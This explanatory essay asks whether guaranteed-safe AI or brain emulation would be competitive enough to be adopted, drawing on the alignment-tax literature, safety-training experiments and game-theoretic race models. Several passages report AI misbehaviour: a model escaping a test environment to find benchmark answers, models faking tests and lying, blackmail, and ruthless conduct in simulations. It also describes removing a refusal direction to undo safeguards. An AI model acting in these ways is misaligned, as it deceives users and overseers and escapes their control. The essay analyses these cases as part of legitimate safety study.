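# Whether a successful alignment moonshot would be competitive enough to be adopted

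## The question and the ideas it depends on

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, and on keeping them doing so as they become more capable. Most of this work aims to improve the models that companies already sell. A few research programmes have the harder aim of building AI whose safety rests on its design and not only on testing. An *alignment moonshot* is a programme of this kind that has a low chance of success.

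Most arguments about alignment moonshots are about whether they can work. But even if one works and its safety case survives scrutiny, people might not use the finished system if it is slower than its rivals, more expensive, or three years late. This matters because a safe system reduces danger only if it replaces an unsafe one or somebody uses it to keep unsafe ones in check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes one such moonshot, concedes that a technical solution is not enough if the world does not implement it, but then concentrates on the technical half of the problem.

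A successful moonshot would have to compete with the *mainstream system*, meaning a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general models) that its developer builds and makes safe by the methods leading developers use now. Those methods rely heavily on testing. Evaluators put a finite set of questions to the model and estimate from its answers how often it misbehaves, and skilled "red-teamers" try to provoke the worst outputs they can. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple 2024), the thesis behind a research programme of the British funding agency ARIA, points out that finding a problem in such tests is good evidence that it exists, but finding none gives little confidence about the prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They draw hope for something better from bridge engineering.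 About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Guaranteed-safe AI* is AI whose outputs or behaviour carry a checkable, quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including the modellers' uncertainty about those effects. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the AI system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. Without a world model, one could check only how outputs relate to inputs, but most of the harm people worry about comes from the effects of those outputs on the world.

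A *gatekeeper* is a component that uses these parts to let an AI system act only when a proof or a bound shows that the action meets the specification. The AI system itself can remain a black box.

Dalrymple suggests balancing an electricity grid as one application (the figures here are illustrative). Every five minutes, an AI controller proposes how much each power station should generate. The world model covers the stations, the lines and the weather, with ranges for whatever the engineers cannot predict, such as demand. The specification requires the chance of any line overloading in the next hour to stay below one in a million. The controller submits its plan with an argument that the plan respects this limit for every pattern of demand within the ranges, and the gatekeeper checks the argument. If the argument holds, the plan goes to the power stations. Otherwise, the gatekeeper switches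 to a backup policy, which is a more cautious controller that does the job less well but has stronger guarantees across a wider range of conditions.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten thousand, this bound falls to roughly 90 per cent after a thousand steps, or about three and a half days of decisions made every five minutes. No grid operator would accept that, so a real system would need a better model and the monitors they recommend to detect when events stop matching it.

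Guarantees are easiest to write in narrow domains such as a power grid, where engineers at least know the physics. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, somebody would have to define harm and then model how the advice would affect a stranger's life. This difference strongly affects where anyone could use guarantees.

The word "guarantee" also covers different levels of assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0, where there is no quantitative assurance, to 10, where the proof is short enough for a person to read and check. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier runs for a finite time and its users know how much possible behaviour remains unexamined. Dalrymple's programme also accepts level 7, where the check would be complete only if it ran forever.

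### Formal verification and proof certificates

The best argument a controller can give a gatekeeper is a mathematical proof. *Formal verification* means producing a machine-checked proof that a system meets a written specification. With a program that sorts lists of numbers, for example, a tester runs it on ten thousand lists and looks at the results. A verifier writes down, in a formal language, that the output must contain the same numbers as the input in ascending order, and proves that the code satisfies this for every list of any length. The proof cannot show that the specification was the right one, though. If the specification left out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

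A *proof certificate* is a proof written out as a finite object that a simple program can check. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, which takes a long search even though anyone can recognise the needle. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. Gatekeepers depend on this difference because it lets an opaque, untrusted AI search for the proof while people have to trust only the checker, the world model and the specification.

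*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that any gatekeeper that relies on checkable evidence, such as a certificate, and never clears an unsafe program will fail to clear some safe ones. For example, consider a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true, so no such gatekeeper can currently clear it.

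This is a worst-case result. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, and found that the obstruction comes from the adversarial cases and is not typical. A time limit removes the obstruction in principle (the grid plan covers only an hour), but a checker that is always right must then use nearly as much computation on some programs as running them for the whole period would. For users, this means that a gatekeeper will sometimes block a safe and useful action or take a long time to approve it.

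### Whole brain emulation

The other moonshot, which does not rely on a proof, is *whole brain emulation*: a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A language model trained on a diary is a simulation. It can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if a user brings up a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it has none, because it runs the same causal processes as the original brain.

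Building a brain emulation involves recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, mapping the brain's wiring after death from very thin slices, and fitting a computer model to both kinds of data. Nobody is close to doing this for a human. No method can yet record individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

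Emulation matters for safety because an AI with the architecture of a human mind might be easier to align with human values. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a theorem about behaviour, whereas emulation relies on the character of the person copied, which helps only if the copy is faithful and the person was a good choice. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulation could be an alternative road to powerful AI, or a way to multiply trusted human thinking during a critical period. It argues that emulations are unlikely to exist in time for either, and that the first ones will probably be slow and expensive. Some of the field's own researchers have also become less confident in the idea. Maximilian Schons writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up emulation mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI, but is now less certain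 of that reasoning because AI has moved so fast.

### The safety penalty

Each of these systems would carry a *safety penalty*, which is whatever capability, money or time people give up by using it instead of a less safe rival. Much of the literature calls this the alignment tax, which the EA Forum's entry on the term defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes lost performance as well as money, and describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system loses nothing and there is no reason to prefer an unsafe one, while with the maximum tax, making the system safe makes it useless.

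Designing an AI system to be verifiable can make it less capable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes one approach, which is to distil what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify, but the code may reproduce only part of the network's skill. The document compares this to a physicist, who can typically program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing they use to recognise their mother.

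Two arguments suggest a smaller penalty. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers must pay for rigorous testing again with each new model, whereas a good specification and good verification tools could be reused for later models at much lower extra cost. That seems right if the tools get built and the specifications carry over, but no one has shown either for general-purpose AI. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and argues that alignment is a benefit rather than a penalty, because GPT-4 is both better aligned and far more useful than the raw model underneath it. But hardly any customers want the raw model. They would compare the safe system with the best finished product on sale, and the safe system may well carry a penalty relative to that product.

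In his talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano maps the field and treats this penalty as a problem for both technical research and policy. He distinguishes two responses. One is to get developers to accept the penalty, by persuading them individually or by coordinating whole groups. The other is to reduce it, by making inherently safer kinds of algorithm more competitive or by finding ways to make existing algorithms safe. A gatekeeper around a frontier model is an attempt to make existing algorithms safe, while emulation would be a new kind of system that would need to become much more competitive. Purchasing rules and laws are ways to get developers to accept the penalty.

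### Performance, cost and date

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways a system can be competitive. A system is *performance-competitive* if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, *cost-competitive* if it is about as cheap to build and run, and *date-competitive* if it is ready as soon as they are, or not much later. Value learning, which means training state-of-the-art AI to have human values, is an example of a method that does well on performance and cost but fails on date. The resulting system would keep most of the original AI's ability at little extra expense. But Kokotajlo's impression, which he calls only a hot take, was that value learning is harder to get right than other proposals and so would take longer to get working.

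Whether a given failure is fatal depends on how the competition unfolds. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI that reaches a certain level of performance then improves so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, would lose. In another scenario, AI agents take over the economy gradually, across decades. The designs with the best mix of performance and cost spread, and a delay of 100 days doesn't matter.

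In the fast scenario, a safe system only has to perform well enough to set off the same runaway improvement, even if better designs exist. Performance also depends on the task. Kokotajlo suspects that an AI designed to avoid large effects on the world could compete in ordinary commerce yet be a poor adviser to a national leader in a struggle for power.

### What "adopted" can mean

In its fullest and most demanding sense, adoption means that people stop using mainstream systems and use a safe one instead. Dalrymple takes seriously the objection that even if developers could train provably safe systems, "no one would really use them" because the economy would take up mainstream AI. Dalrymple also accepts that safety is irrelevant unless the system is an acceptable substitute. A customer with a free choice looks at quality, price and availability. The safe system has to come close to mainstream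 ones on all three, or be so much better on one that the customer accepts its shortcomings on the others. Its safety counts only as much as the customer values it.

If a law requires the safe system, or sets a standard that only the safe system meets, that system no longer has to match its rivals, because they have to leave the market. It still has to exist by the deadline, do the job tolerably well, and be cheap enough that legislators will pass the law and companies will not move abroad to escape it.

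A safe system might instead fill a niche, such as grid control or medical devices, where it may compete with existing methods rather than a frontier model. Dalrymple looks for applications where unreliability is holding AI back and the methods already in use are often approximate or costly. The safe system has to beat those methods at one task, at a price the operator can justify, and it can do so even if it is years behind frontier models. Mainstream systems would still be used everywhere else.

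The remaining possibility is that a government, a company or a coalition uses a safe system for one decisive purpose, perhaps without ever selling it. That purpose is usually *stabilisation*, which means ending or shortening the *acute risk period*, the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building or releasing unsafe AI. Market share is irrelevant to this use, and price hardly matters to an actor with a state's budget. The system has to perform well enough for the task, such as defending a country's infrastructure against hostile AI, and timing becomes critical because it has to be ready before the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Dalrymple's thesis also covers this use. It sets a target of making the world safe enough in under 15 years, with guaranteed-safe systems yielding more than 5 per cent of the potential value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. That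 fraction would be far too little to compete in an open market.

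## How much frontier developers already give up for safety

Mainstream systems also have a safety penalty, because their developers pay people to rate answers, spend weeks on tests, and refuse requests that customers would have paid for. If that penalty were large, a moonshot could have a large one too and still compete. Evidence from language models suggests that the penalty is small, and that in some respects safety work makes the systems more competitive.

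### Three kinds of cost

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the penalty into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is any ability the model loses through alignment. A *development tax* is what the developer spends on the work, such as researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into one aligned well enough to release. Leike compares a model with its own unaligned version, whereas Kokotajlo's similar division into performance, cost and date compares it with its rivals.

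Leike also suggests measuring lost ability by how much extra computing it would take to recover it. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned original, it uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100 per cent. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 per cent. (Leike gives 40 per cent, which counts the first answer as extra.) On this scale, a gatekeeper that sent back half of all plans for another attempt would carry a tax of about 100 per cent, not counting the checking itself.

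Leike's figures for the other two taxes come from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. His rough guess was that the whole effort cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, and he thought most of this cost would not grow with the size of the model. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and later alignment work took about three because the team could reuse code and data. He did not expect such savings to continue indefinitely, arguing that developers will need new techniques once models do work that people struggle to judge.

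Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since business customers can switch suppliers easily. He cited DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, although the products also differed in other ways. Outside the market, a developer could tolerate a far higher tax. Suppose AI systems do the alignment research for the next model, and that without a tax this would cost 1 per cent of the model's development budget. A tax of 1,000 per cent would raise the cost to 11 per cent, which is probably bearable. Delay would be a bigger problem, because alignment research has to keep up with the models it is for.

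### What safety training costs in ability

Early measurements were reassuring. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) found that modest interventions, such as a well-chosen prompt, did not harm the performance of large models. InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation, but mixing ordinary training text into the alignment stage removed most of the loss. Human raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to a raw GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work in which researchers used several methods to reduce the loss, though a slight one remained.

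Larger losses appeared with reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on either of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The responses in DirectRefusal refused after a short, fixed piece of reasoning, while those in SafeChain contained long chains of reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 questions it had not seen.

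| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. The performance tax was severe even though the development tax was trivial, with either kind of safety training taking 15 minutes or less on eight H200 chips.

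Frontier developers probably lose much less than this. Huang and colleagues trained a finished model on a small dataset, whereas DeepSeek describes a second round of reinforcement learning meant to improve safety and reasoning together. One of the three tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40 to 13 per cent amounts to eight questions. The loss also varied between models. One model trained by DeepSeek lost just one point with SafeChain on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, though its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent.

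SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data do less damage when they resemble the target model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting the safety examples to match the target model's output. Compared with plain training on the original examples, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 per cent higher with the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2 per cent higher with another, while safety held up. The further the examples were from the model's own output, the more reasoning ability the model lost. *SAVeR²* (2026) sets a stricter target, requiring the model to reason at least as well after safety training as before, and pursues it with reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards.

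Developers can give up less for safety by starting alignment work earlier, when a model first learns from text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text about AI to this early training data and found only a marginal effect on general ability. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement as well as harmless to performance. Adding documents to existing training data is very simple. A moonshot that needs a world model, a formal specification and a verifier would be complicated to implement, even if the finished system lost no ability.

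Safety training that requires few resources can also be easy to undo. For its comparisons, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) makes unsafe versions of four open models by removing a single "refusal direction" from their weights. This removes the refusals but leaves most of the models' abilities intact. Mainstream methods therefore have a weakness when developers publish the weights. But a gatekeeper would not obviously do better, since anyone who had the weights of the AI it contains could run that AI without the gatekeeper.

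### Penalties that companies accepted in 2026

These experiments measure how much performance models lose to safety training, but not how much a company will knowingly give up. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer whose name is unrelated to alignment moonshots, provided an unusually clear figure in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and nobody can withdraw after release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that fear of AI-driven hacking was growing.

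*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, so the company gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than K3. The cuts put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent. But K3.1 Pro remained close to the top in ordinary coding. According to Kimi's technical post, it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

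Anthropic restricts access to its models' dangerous abilities rather than removing them. In June 2026 it launched one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone but passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which had some of these safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both products at the same price and says organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

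For most users the penalty was slight. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. *Behold Mythos!* reports that even with the weaker model answering in those cases, Fable 5 came first on a broad index of AI ability, four points ahead of the next model, which was also Anthropic's. The company could therefore give up some performance and stay in the lead.

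Biologists lost much more, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the general release by "weeks or months". In Leike's terms, the company accepted a performance tax to avoid a time-to-deployment tax. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained of sessions stopping halfway through harmless work. About two months after the launch, Anthropic retrained the filters and cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent, but it still kept Fable 5 from professional biology research and drug development.

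Anthropic had also placed hidden limits on the use of Fable 5 for developing frontier language models. After a backlash, it made them visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Customers evidently dislike a safety penalty more when it is hidden from them.

Microsoft has made a broader promise in a 37-page draft code, which aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). An agent that put human control ahead of finishing the job might lose sales to one that didn't. But the code is only a draft, so nobody can tell yet what it will cost or whether Microsoft will keep to it once customers are using the models.

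These cases show that developers will give up something for safety without a law that forces them to, but they are weak evidence that any developer would make the sacrifices an alignment moonshot might require. Moonshot AI and Anthropic gave up abilities that few ordinary customers need and that could cause a public disaster for which the company would be blamed. Anthropic can also recover some of the lost business by selling Mythos to approved organisations. A safe-by-design system would more likely be worse at everyday coding and analysis, or arrive years late, and Anthropic was unwilling to wait even a few months for better biology filters.

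### Has mainstream alignment become good enough?

How much anyone should give up for a safer system depends on how dangerous the ordinary one is. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, Dalrymple puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5 per cent, down from 70-something per cent in 2022. He has left the ARIA programme, which continues under Nora Ammann. He still thinks its technical plan is feasible, but says it would have had to be ready by now to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed.

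Dalrymple's optimism begins with an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code and it also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single axis, so that training on one kind of bad behaviour encourages the others, and training on a virtue should do the reverse. He argues that human writing starts a model slightly on the good side, and that training against a written set of principles moves it further. Rewarding a model merely for passing tests moves it towards evil, because deception is one way to pass. He thinks this is why OpenAI's o3 became what he calls a pathological liar. Developers then learned to limit such training, because "a misaligned product doesn't sell".

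If Dalrymple is right, the case for funding a moonshot is much weaker. Even a perfectly safe system could remove only the risk that remains, and most of the dangers he still lists, such as biological misuse and a military first strike, come from what people do with AI and would persist if every model were well aligned. He also points out that governments and companies would readily agree to use only verified AI if everybody knew the risk was very high. They have less reason to agree as the perceived risk falls.

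Much of Dalrymple's evidence is hard for others to assess, because he judged successive models by questioning them about wisdom and concedes that he cannot pass on what he learned. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, doubted that the market punishes misalignment. Dalrymple replied that a model's misalignment will be visible, as o3's was. That applies to faults customers can see, but a model that deceived its users only rarely, or only when the stakes were high, could sell very well.

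Labenz expects something close to this. Extrapolating from recent models, he imagined that in two years AI agents would do three months' work from one instruction, with perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of actively working against the user. Dalrymple accepted the forecast but thought groups of AIs could contain the problem. He argued that if each of 20 AIs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will practically never defect together. The chance of that is about 2 in 10^28 if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as one in a thousand if all 20 are copies that fail in the same circumstances. Dalrymple would therefore vary their instructions and use models from different developers. This should help, though nobody knows how independent such models' failures would be.

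The behaviour of recent models also counts against his view. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Dalrymple counts two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, as steps in the wrong direction, though he thinks Fable 5 is back on track. Labenz sketches a sceptical history of the past few years, in which each generation of models brings new and more sophisticated bad behaviour, such as deception and then blackmail. In this history, developers reduce the bad behaviour but don't eliminate it. He also mentions the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who complains that Claude fakes tests and lies to him, and that this isn't very rare.

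Good behaviour in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. Labenz thinks most heavy users would call Claude the best-aligned model, yet it was ruthless in business simulations run by Andon Labs, while OpenAI's GPT played fairly. Dalrymple thinks this is because Anthropic tells Claude during training that it is in an evaluation and that trying to break the evaluation is good, though he admits he cannot prove it. The instruction is meant to give bad behaviour in training an innocent excuse, but he suspects that Claude learned to ignore the rules whenever a situation looks like a simulation. If he is right, a model can be good in one context and ruthless in another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any virtuous training moves the whole model along a single axis of good and evil. Good behaviour in everyday use, which is what customers see, would also be limited evidence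 of how a model will behave elsewhere.

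## When it is rational to accept a slower but safer system

How much income or time a developer should give up for a safer system depends on how likely the ordinary system is to cause a disaster and on what rival developers do. If the developer waits for a safe design while its rivals go ahead with ordinary ones, it may lose the market and still suffer the disaster it was trying to avoid. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can be used to calculate when waiting makes sense. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple used a small game to argue that rivals could agree to wait for guaranteed-safe AI.

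### Two players and two designs

Two players, such as companies or countries, race to develop AI, and each chooses either a safe design or a mainstream one. The chance of an accident is p_S with the safe design and p_M with the mainstream one. Dalrymple sets p_S at 0.6 per cent and p_M at 50 per cent. He chose 50 per cent because he considers it the least confident assumption, not because anyone has measured it. An accident is worth 0 to both players. Winning with a mainstream system that turns out to be aligned is worth 1, and the loser then gets a fraction β of that value, which Dalrymple sets at 10 per cent.

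The safe design earns less at first. For T years, players who choose it use powerful AI only with guarantees, and they earn a fraction α0 of what unconstrained AI would have earned. By then they have ended the acute risk period and can earn the full amount. Later income counts for less, by a factor γ = 1/1.0533 for each year of waiting, which reflects the American interest rate when Dalrymple was writing. The share of AI's total value that the safe design delivers is therefore

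α = α0(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

The first term is the reduced income during the years of restraint, and the second is the full income afterwards.

| Case | α0 | T | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people saw safe designs before the programme | 3% | 30 years | 0.23 |
| Dalrymple's stated minimum for cooperation | 5% | 15 years | 0.49 |
| How people would see them after a successful programme | 6% | 13 years | 0.54 |
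| The reality after a successful programme | 16.9% | 10 years | 0.66 |

Most of α comes from the length of the wait. In the second case, 15 years of reduced income contribute only 0.03 of the 0.49.

For the last case, Dalrymple calculates what each player can expect:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

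If both players choose mainstream, each has an even chance of winning and an even chance of an accident, for an expected payoff of 0.28. A player who chooses mainstream against a safe rival wins 95 per cent of the time but still faces the same chance of an accident.

Mutual restraint is stable if neither player gains by switching alone. Call the chance that a lone safe player wins w, and suppose that the winner of a safe race shares the benefits equally. A player who keeps to the safe design then expects α(1 − p_S). One who switches expects (1 − w)(1 − p_M) + wα(1 − p_S). Subtracting the second term from both sides and dividing by 1 − w gives the condition for stability:

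α(1 − p_S) ≥ 1 − p_M

The left side represents a smaller prize that is almost certain, and the right side represents a gamble for the whole prize. With Dalrymple's numbers, they are 0.66 and 0.50 respectively. His table gives 0.51 for switching because it includes the 5 per cent chance that the lone safe player wins and shares the benefits, which the subtraction removed from both sides.

In Dalrymple's game, the loser of a safe race keeps 99 per cent of the winner's value rather than all of it, which raises the smallest sufficient α from 0.503 to 0.505. His stated minimum of 5 per cent and 15 years therefore falls just short. Players earning 5 per cent could wait about 14 years, which matches the limit for rational cooperation on his chart of the game.

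The assumption about sharing matters far more than this detail. If the loser of a safe race kept only 10 per cent, as in the mainstream race, the expected value of mutual restraint would fall from 0.66 to 0.36. Switching would be worth 0.48, so both players would switch. An agreement to use safe designs would therefore also need a credible promise to share the benefits.

### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

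When α is below about 0.28, the players are in *deadlock*. Both would rather race each other than hold back together, so there is no agreement worth making. Dalrymple thought most people saw guaranteed-safe AI this way in 2024, expecting it to take 30 years and earn almost nothing in the meantime.

Between 0.28 and 0.505, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Any agreement to hold back therefore collapses unless somebody enforces it.

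When the accident risk exceeds 50.5 per cent, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either can catch a hare alone. Each player holds back if it expects the other to hold back, and races if it expects the other to race. In Dalrymple's best case, a player would choose the safe design regardless of what the other did only if the accident risk exceeded about 93 per cent.

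Dalrymple's programme therefore had to persuade the players that they were in a stag hunt, rather than produce a system that could beat mainstream AI in the market. But players in a stag hunt must also trust each other. In the best case, a player should choose the safe design only if it is at least 57 per cent confident that its rival will do the same. In the case of 6 per cent and 13 years, the required confidence is 87 per cent, because the gain from cooperating is small compared with the loss from being the only one to hold back.

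### When the risk looks smaller

Dalrymple's result depends heavily on assuming a 50 per cent chance of an accident, a figure few people building AI would accept. If mainstream AI has a 10 per cent chance of an accident and the safe design almost none, α has to be about 0.9, and restraint can last only about two years. The table applies the condition to other levels of risk, with p_S near zero.

| Accident risk of mainstream AI | α needed | Longest restraint if the safe design earns 5% | If it earns 16.9% | If it earns 50% |
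|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 | 26 years | 36 years | no limit |
| 50% | 0.50 | 14 years | 18 years | no limit |
| 25% | 0.75 | 6 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.0 year | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |

When the accident risk is low, raising the safe design's income from 5 to 16.9 per cent extends the period of rational restraint by only a few months. If the risk is close to Dalrymple's latest estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is below 5 per cent, about one year of restraint is now rational in his game.

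The discount rate also greatly affects how long players could wait. Dalrymple tries a rate of 1 per cent, which suits someone concerned with the distant future. At that rate, players who put the risk at 10 per cent could wait about 11 years instead of two. A government might be that patient, but a company that has to pay lenders and investors at market rates probably could not be.

Setting the value of an accident at 0 is harder to defend. It makes a disaster no worse than earning nothing, and only slightly worse than losing the race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, instead lets disaster be many times worse than winning is good. If it is D times worse, the condition (with p_S near zero) becomes

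α ≥ 1 − p_M(1 + D)

In the essay, players who pause earn nothing, so α is 0 and the condition holds once p_M reaches 1/(1 + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough to make even an indefinite pause stable. If disaster is four times as bad, the same risk requires an α of 0.5, and players earning 5 per cent can again hold out for about 14 years.

How long restraint is rational therefore depends as much on what the players could lose as on the odds. A company's investors can lose only what they put in, so D is near zero for them, while a government is responsible for its citizens' lives. But one reply to the essay points out that individual leaders may hope AI will save them from ageing and death, and so may value winning almost as much as they fear disaster.

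Even where the arithmetic favours the safer system, it is hard to believe that anyone would give up 95 per cent of AI's potential income for 14 years. The calculation compares lifetime totals, but a company can go bankrupt long before it earns the second half of its income. The first years would be the hardest. Halfway through a 14-year agreement, α would have risen from about 0.5 to 0.71, giving the players more reason to continue. But if they had meanwhile come to think that mainstream AI carried a 25 per cent risk rather than 50, they would need an α of 0.75, and the agreement would still fail.

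### Checking that rivals comply

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that an agreement in a stag hunt does not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. Verification can also help in a prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation to switch comes from the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. If the rival noticed at once and could join the race on equal terms, switching would bring only the payoff from mutual racing. Under these conditions, at a 10 per cent risk, the α needed would fall from 0.9 to about 0.5, and players earning 5 per cent could hold out for about 14 years instead of two.

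Guaranteed-safe AI might make some of this checking easier. Dalrymple wanted the programme's software to be open so that many actors could verify certificates from each other's AI systems, proving that the systems complied with internationally agreed norms. But each certificate would cover only one system, so it could not show whether the owner was running another elsewhere. To check that, the players would need some way to inspect each other's data centres.

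### More players and more speeds

The more rivals a player has, the more confident it must be that each will hold back before it does so itself. If one defector is enough to restart the race and the payoffs stay as in Dalrymple's best case, a player with five rivals should hold back only if all five are likely to. Assuming the rivals decide independently, the required confidence in each rises from 57 per cent with one rival to about 89 per cent with five.

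The players will also disagree about the risk. Each applies the condition using its own estimate, so the agreement lasts only as long as the most optimistic player is willing to wait. If five companies put the chance of an accident at 50 per cent and would wait 14 years, but a sixth puts it at 10 per cent and would wait only two, the agreement lasts two years.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of AI races, assumes that the first AI will be very powerful, so each team has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. It finds that extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other.

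This is compatible with the case for verification, which concerns a different kind of knowledge. A team that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up, but one that learns its rivals are keeping an agreement has less reason to. Even knowledge of capabilities may not always be harmful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which revealing capabilities publicly reduced the risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guaranteed victory.

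*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, rather than choosing between two designs. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company knows more about controlling its AI when it reaches each level of capability. In the model, three racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent.

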